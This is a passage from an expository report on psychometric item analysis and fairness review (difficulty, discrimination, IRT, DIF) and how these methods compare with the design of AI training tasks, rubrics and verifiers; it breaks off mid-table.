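The statistics can't prove that a key is wrong, however. Stronger examinees may choose another option because they noticed an exception that makes it defensible too, or because their course taught them a misconception. Subject experts have to decide which explanation is right. The bar examiners run this kind of check even on scored questions. After each exam, before calculating scaled scores, staff review the statistics for every scored question. Members of the drafting committee then discuss the suspicious ones by teleconference, including any that proved extremely difficult or drew complaints from examinees, and confirm that the scoring system has the right answer.

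### What 200 examinees can show

All these statistics come from a sample, so another group of examinees would have produced slightly different numbers. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For difficulty, it is √(p(1 − p) / N). With a difficulty of 0.60 and 200 examinees, the standard error is 0.035 and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.67, which is precise enough to tell a hard item from an easy one.

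Discrimination is harder to pin down. The usual method is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(N − 3). For r = 0.20, z is 0.203. With 200 examinees the standard error is 0.071, so the interval for z runs from 0.063 to 0.342. Converted back, this gives a correlation between 0.06 and 0.33. An item that scores 0.20 might therefore be nearly useless or rather good. The table shows the interval around the same observed value for other numbers of examinees.

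| Examinees | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 50 | −0.08 to 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| 800 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 to 0.24 |

Four times as many examinees are needed to halve the interval. (The method is approximate for items scored right or wrong, and least accurate for very easy and very hard ones.)

Some good items will therefore fail a pretest by chance. Suppose a programme rejects items with a correlation below 0.20 and tries each one on 200 examinees. An item with a true correlation of 0.25 will fail about 23 per cent of the time, and one with a true correlation of 0.10 will pass about 8 per cent of the time. The USMLE programme required only a positive correlation. That rule catches badly reversed items like the shirt question, but an item unrelated to the rest of the exam has an even chance of passing.

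### Item response theory

Both p and the item-rest correlation depend on who takes the test. Item response theory (IRT) tries to separate the item from the group. It gives each examinee an ability, θ, usually on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and it gives each item a curve that relates ability to the chance of success. In the two-parameter model the curve is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

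The parameter b is the item's difficulty in the IRT sense. It is the ability at which an examinee has an even chance of answering correctly, so a higher b means a *harder* item, whereas a higher p means an easier one. The parameter a is the discrimination. It sets how steeply the curve rises, and the slope at θ = b is a / 4. These are the chances of success on two items with the same b and different values of a:

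| Ability θ | a = 1.2, b = 1 | a = 0.4, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8% | 31% |
| 0 | 23% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 77% | 60% |
| 3 | 92% | 69% |

A right answer to the item with a = 1.2 is much better evidence that the examinee's ability is above 1. This difference is measured by the item's information at each ability, a² × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ)). At θ = 1 the steeper item gives 0.36 and the flatter one 0.04, so nine flat items measure ability there as precisely as one steep item. At θ = −1 the steep item's information falls to 0.11. A single correlation can't show how an item's usefulness changes with ability. A licensing body that only wants to know who is above the pass mark can use the curves to choose the items that are most informative at that mark.

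The curve also predicts how different groups will do. In a group with an average ability of 1, half the examinees should answer the steep item correctly. In a group with an average of 0 and the same spread, about 27 per cent should. The difficulty p differs between the groups while a and b stay the same, as long as the model fits and the developer has put both groups on one scale. Testing programmes usually do this by giving both groups some of the same items. The bar exam uses a small set of old scored questions, called equators, that represents the whole exam in content and difficulty.

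IRT has its own assumptions. Under the two-parameter model, the weakest examinees have almost no chance of answering a hard item, but somebody who guesses blindly at a three-option question will be right a third of the time. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor, c, to the curve:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Each extra parameter requires more data to estimate. Bashkov and Clauser note that programmes with few examinees may not be able to estimate the curves reliably, and that even some large programmes, including the SAT, screen new items with the classical statistics.

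### Cut-offs and survival rates

Developers need to decide which values are acceptable. The textbooks that Bashkov and Clauser review mostly tell developers to consider the purpose of the test when judging difficulty. Items below 0.30 are often a problem, especially if their discrimination is negative. Items as easy as 0.95 can be acceptable in an end-of-course exam, where most students should know the material. Items between about 0.40 and 0.60 tend to give the most reliable scores across a wide range of ability.

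The rules for discrimination are more precise, but there is little evidence for them. In 1965 the American testing specialist Robert Ebel suggested discarding or heavily revising items with an upper-lower index below 0.20, revising those between 0.20 and 0.29, and leaving the rest mostly unchanged. The ticket question, at 0.39, would need little or no revision. Ebel based these figures on experience. Some later authors repeated the 0.20 threshold and applied it to other statistics, while others recommend 0.15, 0.10 or anything above zero. Bashkov and Clauser found no empirical study supporting any of these recommendations. The 2014 Standards set no threshold and say only that developers should justify and document how they evaluate items.

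The same cut-off can also mean different things. Many programmes use the biserial correlation, which assumes that a continuous ability lies behind the right and wrong answers. It is related to the point-biserial by

r_bis = r_pb × √(p(1 − p)) / h,

where h is the height of the standard normal curve at the point that divides it into the proportions p and 1 − p. A point-biserial of 0.20 equals a biserial of 0.25 when half the examinees answer correctly, and of 0.34 when 90 per cent do. So a programme that switches from one statistic to the other and keeps its cut-off at 0.20 has changed its standard, particularly for easy items.

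Bashkov and Clauser, who work for the American Board of Internal Medicine, tried to find the best cut-offs for one of its certification exams by simulation. They began with more than 3,000 items whose two-parameter curves they already knew, and applied 20 combinations of rules. The minimum biserial correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.30 and the maximum p from 0.80 to 0.95. From the items that survived each combination they repeatedly drew 200-item exams, simulated the answers of about 2,000 examinees, and counted how often the exam reached the right pass or fail decision. Stricter rules gave better decisions, but the improvement slowed sharply once the rules had removed about 22 per cent of the items. Two combinations were close to this point:

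- a correlation of at least 0.15 and a p of at most 0.90, which removed 22 per cent of items and classified 93 per cent of examinees correctly
- a correlation of at least 0.20 and a p of at most 0.95, which removed 23 per cent and classified 94 per cent correctly

The Board chose the second, partly because its doctors wanted to keep some easy questions that every candidate should get right. The result supports the traditional 0.20, but only for this exam. The simulated examinees also answered exactly as the model predicts, so the simulation can't show how much harm comes from items that don't fit the model, such as one with two defensible answers.

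Few programmes publish how many of their items survive. In a 1999 evaluation for the National Academies of a planned set of American school tests, the evaluators estimated from their own experience that between 30 and 70 or even 75 per cent of items usually survive when screening includes data from examinees. In the USMLE data, exactly half of the 5,918 items survived, meaning that they had a p between 0.30 and 0.95 and a positive correlation. The exact split suggests that Yaneva and colleagues may have balanced their sample, though they present it as consistent with the common advice to pretest at least twice as many items as the exam needs. Of the items that failed, 78 per cent were too easy or too hard, and 22 per cent failed on the correlation.

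*Automated item evaluation* (Maeda and Lu, 2026) covers a much larger set, 52,759 items from American state tests in English and mathematics. The programme had permanently rejected 34 per cent of them, including items that failed before any pretest (14 per cent of the whole set). Of the items that reached students, about 23 per cent were later rejected, and some of those had already been in use for a while or had problems unrelated to their content, such as corrupted data.

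These survival rates can't be used to compare writers' skill, because programmes apply different criteria. According to Mountain Measurement, many large programmes set their criteria based on how many items they need for the next version of the exam. A programme that is short of items can raise its survival rate by loosening its criteria.

### Predicting the statistics without examinees

Experts can't reliably tell from the text which items will fail. If they could, programmes could save a lot of examinees' time. Trained writers produced all of the USMLE items, following rules against giveaway clues and irrelevant detail, and 2,959 of the items still failed. Yaneva and colleagues remark that even with well-trained writers, programmes have generally been unable to identify the failures without answers from examinees.

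Their own attempt to do it by computer worked only slightly better than chance. They gave a statistical classifier 113 measurements of each item's language, such as sentence length and word frequency, along with numerical representations of its meaning and a measure of how easily a search program could find the answer in medical abstracts. The classifier reached an F1 score of 55.8 out of 100, where random guessing would score 50. On new items, a related model's predictions had a correlation of 0.26 with actual difficulty and 0.17 with actual discrimination.

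Language models have improved greatly since then, so *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 of them. It used 793 reading-comprehension items from Cambridge English exams, each with a discrimination value from a pretest on real students. The models saw the passage, question, options and key, and predicted the discrimination value. Each model was given four prompts, one with no role and three telling it to act as a test-taker of low, medium or high proficiency, which made 168 combinations of model and prompt.

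The items came from four levels of English, and average discrimination was higher at the lowest level (0.41) than at the highest (0.24). A model could therefore seem to do well by recognising the level. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues mainly report how well the models ranked items *within* a level, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The median across the 168 combinations was 0.012. The highest was 0.172, from GPT-5.5 in the low-proficiency role, and even that is probably too high because they picked it out after seeing all 168 results. When they showed three of the models some examples with the correct values, the predictions moved into a realistic range but the ranking within levels did not improve.

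Noise in the human data can't explain such a low correlation. Even if only 200 students had answered each item, a perfect prediction would still correlate at roughly 0.87 with the published values.

Chen and colleagues got better results by having the models take the test. They gave each item, without the key, to all 168 combinations of model and prompt, treated each combination as an examinee, and calculated an item-rest correlation from the answers. These values had a rank correlation of 0.231 with the human ones. Almost all of the signal came from differences between models. When the examinees were the four prompts of a single model, the average correlation was −0.006. Telling a model to act as a weak student barely affected its score. On average, accuracy was only 0.56 percentage points higher with the high-proficiency prompt than with the low-proficiency one, and the scores for the three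 roles were in the right order for just 8 of the 42 models. The models could partly predict which wrong options people would choose (a correlation of 0.315), but they were much worse at predicting which ones would attract weaker students in particular (0.086).

A correlation of 0.231 is too weak for the predictions to replace a pretest. Their typical error was 0.27, twice what the researchers would have got by giving every item the average value. The predictions might still help decide which items a human should look at first. When Chen and colleagues flagged the fifth of items with the lowest predicted discrimination, they caught 41 per cent of the items whose discrimination among human test takers was 0.2 or less, and about one in four flagged items was that weak. The study covers only reading comprehension, and the items were public before many of the models were trained, so some models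 may have seen the answers.

Maeda and Lu had more success in August 2026 when they trained a model to predict whether the testing programme had accepted or rejected an item, for any reason, rather than to predict a statistic. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, first wrote two sentences criticising or praising each item. One text classifier learned from the items and another from these comments, and a final model combined the two.

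On items not seen in training, the combined model was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 66 per cent for accepting everything. The model's AUC was 0.80, meaning it gave a randomly chosen rejected item a higher probability of rejection than a randomly chosen accepted one 80 per cent of the time. Without the critiques the AUC was 0.76, so most of the signal came from the item text. Asking the small model directly whether to accept or reject each item gave an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing, though much larger models might do better.

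The model's practical value depends on the threshold a developer sets. If 340 of 1,000 new items would eventually be rejected, the default setting flags 218 of them and, by mistake, 125 of the 660 good ones. Maeda and Lu also tried a lower threshold, which flags 306 of the bad items but also 383 good ones. The lower threshold makes sense if software can write new items almost for free, since only 311 items go on to human review and pretesting, and only 34 of those are bad. It would be a poor choice if experts had spent hours on each item. Generated items need checking in either case. In *Using Generative AI for Item Development*, Cheban-Gore, Belwalkar and Curnow prompted ChatGPT-4 with details of the target population and advice on item writing, and a pilot with about 700 people still found items with poor statistics.

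Maeda and Lu's model also depends on the procedure that it might partly replace. It was trained on tens of thousands of past decisions about items, 86 per cent of which the programme had tried on students. A new programme has no such archive. The model was not given the reading passages, pictures or answer keys, so it had no direct way to detect a wrong key like the one in the shirt question. It seems to have learned more about difficulty than about discrimination. Its predicted probability of rejection correlated −0.30 with the proportion of students who answered correctly, but only −0.06 with the item-total correlation. It was much better on mathematics (AUC 0.86) than on English (0.72), perhaps because many of the English rejections were due to the passages it was not given.

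Its performance also varied with the reason for rejection, although only 19 per cent of the rejected items had a usable reason on record. At the default threshold, it caught 66 per cent of items that the programme had rejected for their statistics, but only 27 per cent of those rejected over bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility. Maeda and Lu conclude that people still need to review items for these problems.

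## Fairness review and differential item functioning

Testing programmes look for biased or insensitive items in two ways. Reviewers read the items before the pretest, and afterwards statisticians compare how different groups of examinees did on each one. The two checks often pick out different items.

### What fairness reviewers look for

ETS ran fairness reviews voluntarily from the 1960s and made them compulsory in 1980. In its *Guidelines for Developing Fair Tests and Communications*, ETS (2022) calls a test fair if its scores are equally valid for the different groups who take it. Under this definition, a test can be fair even if groups have different average scores. Mathematics majors, for example, outscore English majors on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examinations because they know more mathematics. But if two ways of measuring the same thing are equally valid and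 practical, ETS prefers the one with the smaller gap between groups.

Reviewers look for anything outside the construct that could hold some examinees back, often a piece of knowledge. For example, a multiplication item that asks how many metres are in 1.8 kilometres also requires knowledge of the metric system, which an examinee who grew up with miles may lack. The same item is fair on a test of metric conversion. ETS also tells writers to avoid American coins in arithmetic items, regional words such as "hoagie" where "sandwich" would do, and specialist terms such as "joist" or "margin call", unless the construct requires them.

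Other material may upset examinees, who are already anxious and short of time. ETS lists topics to avoid, including abortion, suicide, genocide, pandemics and hunting for sport. Reviewers judge how directly an item raises a topic. They would accept an item about the average speed of a car, even though some examinees have been in car accidents, but reject one about the average number of children killed in car accidents each year, unless the test needs it. Reviewers also check for hidden references, such as the number 88, which stands for a Nazi salute.

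Stereotypes can be obvious or implied by an assumption. ETS objects to the sentence "Surprisingly, a girl won first prize in the science fair", and to passages that assume all children have a backyard or live with two parents. It also bars stereotypes from wrong answers, because an examinee who chooses a wrong answer believes it is correct. Physical barriers include graphs that distinguish lines only by colour, and the letter A as a variable, which can sound like "uh" when someone reads the question aloud.

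ETS allows almost any of this material if the construct requires it and no equally good substitute exists. A detailed description of a disease may be too upsetting for a school reading test but necessary in an exam for doctors. ETS warns reviewers against being too strict as well as too lenient, since a test without realistic material may measure the construct badly.

Smarter Balanced's *Test Fairness* describes the fairness procedure of a group of American states that share school tests in English and mathematics, with particular attention to pupils who are still learning English. Writers use books and pencils rather than kitchen appliances in mathematics problems, because pupils are more likely to share the vocabulary of school than that of home. They also watch for English words that resemble a Spanish word with a different meaning, such as "library", which a pupil may take for *librería*,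 a bookshop. They keep technical terms such as "slope" in algebra items because pupils are supposed to know them.

### Who reviews, and what they can reject

A fairness review panel should include people from the groups it is protecting. A checklist in the Buros Center for Testing's *CCC Standards* (2017), a training example for California's community colleges, calls for two panelists from each protected group that makes up at least 2 per cent of the students. The panelists must be independent of the item writers and the test developer. After the review, an item may be removed, revised or kept.

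At Smarter Balanced, experts in accessibility, bias and sensitivity review each item against two checklists. An item must meet every criterion on both before the programme tries it on students, so the reviewers can stop an item without any data. Content experts make the final decision in later discussions of statistical results.

Some of these decisions are matters of taste. *PARCC Bias and Sensitivity Review*, published by ITBE, an association of language teachers in Illinois, is a first-hand account by a panelist for PARCC, another group of states. The panelist had previously argued against an item about dieting, conceding that dieting was common in real life but calling it a poor topic for a test of young teenagers. Another reviewer could reasonably have kept the item.

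Test developers use the same kind of review for questions written by software. *Exploring AI-Enabled Test Practice, Affect, and Test Outcomes in Language Assessment* (Burstein, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for the Duolingo English Test, which generates its items with a language model. After automatic checks, human experts edit the items, check facts and look for content that could disadvantage some groups. Duolingo also tracks how consistently its reviewers judge items.

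### Comparing examinees of equal ability

Fairness reviewers predict how examinees will respond to an item. After a pretest, a developer can use the answers to check whether the item was actually harder for one group. Comparing pass rates isn't enough, because a group with more strong examinees will do better even on a fair item.

A test item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when examinees of equal overall ability perform differently on it depending on their group. Developers call the group they are concerned about the focal group and the comparison group the reference group. They usually measure overall ability by the score on the test itself.

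The Mantel-Haenszel method, which many programmes use, sorts examinees into ability bands and compares the groups within each band. Here are the results of an invented item, with 100 examinees from each group in each band:

| Ability band | Reference group, right / wrong | Focal group, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 80 / 20 | 70 / 30 |
| Weaker | 40 / 60 | 30 / 70 |

The method works with odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In the stronger band the odds are 80/20, or 4, for the reference group and 70/30, or 2.33, for the focal group, so the reference group's odds are 1.71 times as high. In the weaker band they are 1.56 times as high. The Mantel-Haenszel formula combines the bands into one common odds ratio:

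α = Σ(R_r × W_f / N) / Σ(R_f × W_r / N).

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers in a band, the subscripts r and f stand for the reference and focal groups, and N is the number of examinees in the band. The top of the fraction is 80 × 30 / 200 + 40 × 70 / 200, which is 12 + 14 = 26. The bottom is 70 × 20 / 200 + 30 × 60 / 200, which is 7 + 9 = 16. The common odds ratio is 26 / 16, or 1.625. Without DIF it would be close to 1.

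Test developers usually convert this ratio to the delta scale, on which ETS expresses the difficulty of items:

delta = −2.35 × ln(α).

For this item, delta is −2.35 × 0.486, or −1.14. The minus sign means the item was harder for the focal group than for equally able members of the reference group.

### The A, B and C classes

ETS sorts items into three classes by the size of delta and how confident the developer can be that it isn't due to chance. The last column of the table converts the class limits into percentages for an item that half of the reference group answers correctly.

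| Class | Rule | Focal group's success rate if the reference group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Delta smaller than 1 in either direction, or not significantly different from 0 | Above about 40% |
| B, moderate | Everything between A and C | About 35–40% |
| C, large | Delta of at least 1.5 in either direction, and significantly greater than 1 | About 35% or lower |

The invented item belongs in class B. Its delta has a standard error of about 0.52, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2.16 to −0.12. With 400 examinees, the true value could fall in any of the three classes. Smarter Balanced simplifies the rule for one-point items by using the size of delta alone, which makes it easier for a small sample to produce a C by chance. For items worth several points, it uses a different statistic and requires statistical significance.

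None of these letters automatically removes an item. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction does not consider a B a reason to keep an item off a test, and NAEP, the national school survey, sometimes uses flagged items after a bias panel and content experts have approved them. Smarter Balanced sends items with a C back to content experts and bias committees, who try to find out what caused the difference.

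*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) lists several alternatives to Mantel-Haenszel, including logistic regression and comparisons of IRT curves, and warns that the methods can give different results for the same item. It also argues against relying on outdated cut-offs.

### Panels and statistics disagree

Reviewers are not good at predicting which items will show DIF. Published comparisons, including one on American teacher certification tests, have mostly found that they do little better than chance.

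Smarter Balanced's figures show how many flagged items get past a careful review. Every item in its 2023–24 pool had met all the criteria on both checklists before any student saw it. These are the DIF results for four comparisons, added up over all grades:

| Focal group | Subject | Items with enough data | Harder for focal group (B or C) | Easier for focal group (B or C) | Rated C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
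| Girls | English | 6,312 | 338 | 288 | 115 |
| English learners | English | 6,137 | 817 | 70 | 87 |
| English learners | Mathematics | 4,764 | 405 | 167 | 52 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander pupils | Mathematics | 5,028 | 247 | 807 | 189 |

The table is not a count of the reviewers' mistakes, because it leaves out any items that reviewers stopped or that the programme dropped after the field test. The items rated C are still in the pool despite a rule that experts must look at them again, but the experts may have had good reason to keep them. An English test is meant to measure English, so some of the 817 items may reflect a skill it should cover. That explanation is weaker for the 405 mathematics items, where difficult wording is a plausible cause.

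Panel reviews and DIF statistics can also lead to different conclusions because they assess different things. A panel would be right to remove an insulting passage even if it didn't change anyone's answers. A group may also do worse on an item because its schools spent less time on a relevant topic, and DIF alone isn't enough to distinguish that from bias.

Some flags are due to chance. If a programme tests 1,000 items that have no DIF at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it will flag about 50. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study by the testing company ACT, notes that when a programme flags only about 5 per cent of its items, many of those flags may be false. A stricter threshold would reduce false flags but miss more items that do have DIF. The same study found that items with high discrimination were more likely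 to favour White examinees and items with low discrimination were more likely to favour minority examinees, a pattern that someone reading the items would be unlikely to notice. Simulations gave no sign that the Mantel-Haenszel method had created the pattern by itself.

Fairness review comes before DIF analysis, so writers and reviewers have already removed the problems they could see, and any DIF that remains comes from causes they missed. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) uses a language model to try to predict gender DIF from the text of test items, and then to identify the words behind the predictions. Because writers had designed these items to avoid bias, the researchers expected any remaining DIF to be rare and hard to identify.

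Reviewers can sometimes find bias that the statistics don't detect. Derek Briggs explains in the tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* that matching examinees on the test's own score fails if every item is biased. If every item in a mathematics test is written in needlessly hard English, English learners will have lower total scores. The method will then match them with weaker pupils from the reference group, and the comparison won't show the bias. Some programmes remove the flagged items from the matching score and repeat the analysis, an ETS procedure that Zwick (2012) examined in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*. This helps when a few items are biased, but not when they all are.

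The statistics also need enough examinees from each group. Native American pupils make up about 1 per cent of those who take the Smarter Balanced tests, and the programme couldn't calculate DIF for them on about two thirds of its English items. For small groups, the panel's review may be the only protection against unfair items.

Even a correct flag does not identify the cause. In Hawaii, pupils in immersion schools take state tests written entirely in Hawaiian. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann, 2025) describes how the testing programme's statisticians could find items with poor discrimination or DIF but could not read them, and the item writers were not trained in statistics. The programme tried using language models to write reports explaining 58 flagged items to the writers. The reports suggested causes such as ambiguous wording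 and overloaded questions, and fluent staff checked each one before the writers saw it. The programme judged the reports by their accuracy and whether staff accepted them. It has not yet shown that items revised in this way perform better.

### Fairness review when the examinee is a model

Many fairness review rules exist to keep examinees from becoming upset or distracted. Neither reaction has an established counterpart in a language model, so ETS's list of topics to avoid is a poor filter for training tasks. Using it could also do harm, because users will ask a model about suicide, abuse and addiction, and a developer who removed every task on these subjects would leave the model without practice in answering such questions well. ETS itself would permit most of these tasks, because their content is part of the ability the developer wants the model to have.

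The rules against needless demands transfer better. ETS wants an item to measure its construct, not the examinee's skill with the test computer. A coding task can go wrong in the same way if the model fails because of an undocumented quirk in the terminal. The developer then sees a low pass rate and may conclude that the programming problem is hard.

Bias in the scoring is more serious. Suppose a rubric is for letters advising a tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit, and one criterion is "says that the landlord has 30 days to repay". That may be the law where the rubric's author lives. If the prompt doesn't say where the tenant lives, a good answer would explain that the deadline depends on local law, or ask. That answer would lose the point, and training would make the model more likely to tell everyone that the limit is 30 days. The harm can therefore go beyond the lost marks that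 an unfair exam item causes, because users who never saw the task can get wrong advice.

The same could happen with dialect or manners. A criterion that requires "correct spelling" may lead a grading model to mark down British spellings. One that rewards a "direct, friendly opening" may train a model to write business letters that readers in another country would find rude. A reviewer from the same background as the author might easily miss the problem, because the criterion describes what both of them regard as normal. This is a good reason to follow testing programmes and use independent reviewers from the groups and places the model will serve.

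Developers could also apply the principle of DIF by taking answers that experts consider equally good, rewriting half of them in another variety of English without changing the content, and comparing how often the verifier accepts the original and rewritten answers. A gap would point to a bias in the criterion or in the model that applies it. Unlike exam developers, they would not have to estimate ability from test scores, because they would already have matched the answers for quality.

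AI benchmarks show some evidence of DIF between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) compares how items function for language models in English and in other languages. In MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, an average of 48.3 per cent of the tested items had significant DIF relative to English. In translated versions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the average was 31.8 per cent. The rates varied widely by language. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69 per cent, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63 per cent. Among the flagged items, the chance of a correct answer shifted by about 38 percentage points on average, measured at each item's difficulty level.

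These rates are far higher than those in the Smarter Balanced pool, though the two use different methods and cut-offs. Poor translation is one possible cause. ETS warns that even an accurate translation can change an item's difficulty, because a common word in one language may be a specialised word in another. Models may also have learned some topics well in English and poorly in Swahili, in which case the item is sound and the DIF reflects a gap in the model's knowledge. As with human examinees, someone who knows the language has to read the item to find the cause. Whatever the cause, a developer who translates training tasks can't assume that the difficulty measured in English still applies.

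### An analogy with verifiers

DIF also resembles a fault in which a verifier accepts one valid way of solving a task and rejects another. This is only an analogy, and DIF analysis was not designed for this use. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal" (2026)* applies the Mantel-Haenszel method to a safety benchmark, but its groups are still made up of examinees, in this case AI models. With verifiers, the groups would be ways of solving the task.

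Suppose a program crashes when a function receives an empty date. One valid repair makes the function handle the empty value. Another checks for the empty value earlier, so the function never receives it. The task writer had the first repair in mind and wrote a test that calls the function directly with an empty date. That test fails every program repaired the second way, even though users would never see a crash.

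| Repair | Rollouts | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Change the function | 60 | 45 |
| Check the value earlier | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 45 |

The developer can find the fault only by separating the rollouts by method, much as an exam developer finds DIF only by separating examinees by group. The overall pass rate of 45 per cent doesn't reveal it, because that would be a good difficulty for an exam item.

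The analogy is imperfect because an examinee belongs to the same group throughout the test, whereas a policy chooses its method and training changes that choice. In this example, the reward would push the policy towards changing the function. Once nearly all rollouts did so, the pass rate would be about 75 per cent and there would be too few rejected repairs to reveal the problem. The developer therefore has to check early in training or collect rollouts from several models.

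Matching is difficult too. DIF compares examinees of equal ability, as measured by the rest of the test, but a rollout attempts only one task and has no other score to match on. A method may also have a low pass rate because it is a bad method that the verifier is right to reject.

The developer has a more direct check than an exam developer does. A programmer can run a rejected repair and see whether the program still crashes, whereas nobody can tell from an examinee's wrong answer whether the examinee would have got the question right in plainer English. If ten of the rejected repairs work, the verifier is at fault, and the developer can conclude this without estimating ability.

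## How AI training tasks are written and reviewed now

Some AI research groups now publish the instructions, review scales and acceptance rules behind their training tasks. Five papers from 2026 give enough detail to compare with the USMLE's procedure. They cover tasks as different as planning a holiday and estimating the weather. In all five, developers describe their own research projects. Companies may keep the rules for their commercial models' training tasks private, so public documents can't show what the whole industry does.

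### A benchmark designed like a test

In 2024, Kardanova and colleagues built a benchmark on teaching and education using evidence-centred design, a method from educational assessment that starts from the conclusion a developer wants to draw and works back to the question. Suppose the developer wants to conclude that a model can help a teacher plan lessons for a mixed-ability class. The developer first asks what behaviour would be evidence of this, such as simplifying the wording of an exercise without removing the mathematics. The developer then writes a task that gives the model a chance to do it, perhaps with an exercise and a description of two pupils who read slowly.

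To build their benchmark, Kardanova and colleagues defined the educational outcomes, wrote a blueprint, and trained education experts in test development. The experts wrote new questions at several levels of difficulty, partly to avoid questions that models had seen in training. Kardanova and colleagues tried the benchmark on a GPT model in Russian and concluded that such models were not yet reliable as independent assistants to teachers, especially on tasks that require deeper thinking. A trial on one model can't show whether the questions separate strong models from weak ones.

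They also describe two related proposals from the same year. Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, by Liu and others, requires designers to define and justify each decision and support it with evidence. PATCH, by Fang and others, has eight steps, from defining the construct to producing scores. Fang's group tried it on GPT-4 and Gemini with released questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics survey.

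*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write small web applications. People, with help from a language model, write requirements that a user could check, such as a panel opening after a click. These requirements then guide the creation of the training tasks and the grading of the finished applications. As in evidence-centred design, the developers decide what counts as success before anyone writes the prompt.

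### Planning what the tasks cover

In *ARISE-RL*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba built a travel-planning benchmark that is the closest equivalent to an exam blueprint in the 2026 papers. It has 100 questions in each of five categories: routes through several places, comparisons of transport, searches for nearby places, one-day trips and longer trips. They sorted the grading criteria by topic only afterwards, using keywords, so the plan fixed the mix of questions but not the mix of abilities that earn marks.

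*RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a published research paper into an environment where a model tries to improve a weak starting program. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They screened 10,800 recent papers, found 2,117 suitable, began work on 213 and stopped after 180 successes. The 180 environments cover 18 fields, with between 6 (machine learning) and 14 (robotics) in each. The team later built 30 more with a different model.

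To qualify, a paper needed a numerical objective, a measured baseline, a metric that a script can compute, a method that fits the computing budget, room for improvement and a licence that permits redistribution. These conditions are sensible for a training task, but they exclude research whose value lies in asking a better question or explaining a puzzling result, so the set underrepresents the construct of research ability.

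At Amazon, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built the training tasks in *QUBRIC* from queries in ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They rewrote the queries, filtered them by difficulty and kept 8,000 for training. A difficulty filter can unintentionally change the mix of topics. If the model already answers most cookery questions well, for example, the filter will remove most of them. A developer with a blueprint would notice the gap and add harder cookery questions.

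### Instructions for authors

Six experts wrote the grading criteria for the two ARISE-RL benchmarks, three for travel planning and three for research reports. Each received a handbook in Chinese and English that explained the background to the tasks, the behaviour a good answer should show, the scoring scale (with worked examples) and the format for criteria about tool use. The main rule was that every criterion must be a single assertion that a grader can check independently, with an explicit condition for passing.

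The handbook applied only to the benchmarks, which measure the model. A language model called the Generator wrote the training tasks, following prompts that Zhang and colleagues publish in full. It had to search the web or call the travel tools before writing a question, and the results had to support the question's criteria. Travel questions had to sound like something a real user would ask, without too many constraints, and the criteria could cover only what the question explicitly requested. For another group of tasks, about services such as hotel booking, the Generator had to set conditions that only one of several similar options met. The other options act as distractors, even though the question doesn't list them.

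In QUBRIC, a language model also writes the criteria, under four rules. Applied to the letter that explains a diagnosis to a patient, the rules would exclude criteria like these:

- "Names the diagnosis and says when to seek help" combines two requirements, so the judge has no fair mark for a letter that meets only one.
- "Gives accurate advice about the inhaler" leaves the judge to work out which advice is accurate.
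- "Has a section headed 'Next steps'" rewards a heading, which a model can add without giving any useful steps.
- "Names the diagnosis" and "identifies the illness as asthma" give two marks for one fact.

Item writers similarly test one point per question, avoid vague words and remove clues that help test-wise examinees. QUBRIC goes further by putting the knowledge needed for grading into the criterion. A judge needs to know some physics to check for "a scientifically accurate explanation", but not to check for "water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding".

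In QUBRIC's tests, judge models applied self-contained criteria more consistently than criteria that relied on the judge's knowledge. Four judges agreed with a fifth at an average kappa of 0.72 on the self-contained criteria and 0.61 on the others, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The size of the gap is uncertain because the sample included 5,327 self-contained cases and only 59 of the other kind, but all four judges had a higher kappa on the self-contained criteria.

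Judges can apply a criterion consistently even when it is wrong. If it contains a false fact, every judge will reward answers that include that fact, as with the criterion that gave every tenant's landlord 30 days. QUBRIC takes its facts from the answers of four other language models, and its checks before training also rely on a model. Concrete criteria leave less room for the judge's mistakes than vague ones, but a subject expert needs to check the concrete criteria.

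Concrete criteria also require a narrow question, because nobody can list everything a good answer to "explain machine learning" might contain. Zhang and colleagues therefore extract key points from the four models' answers, choose one or two, and describe a situation in which a person would have to work them out. A model then checks that the key points still answer the new question, the description doesn't reveal them, the constraints are consistent, and the question has the intended complexity. Exam editors look for similar faults, particularly a missing best answer or a clue in the stem.

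### Multiple-choice rules in a training system

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions in training to help score a policy's answers to medical questions. After the policy answers, a small reader model takes a quiz of four-option questions on the content, using only that answer. If the answer contains the right facts, the reader should be able to choose the right options. The reader's score forms part of the policy's reward.

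A language model writes the quiz questions from a reference answer, and many of its instructions match the rules in testing textbooks.

| Rule in MetaRubric | Classic item-writing rule |
|---|---|
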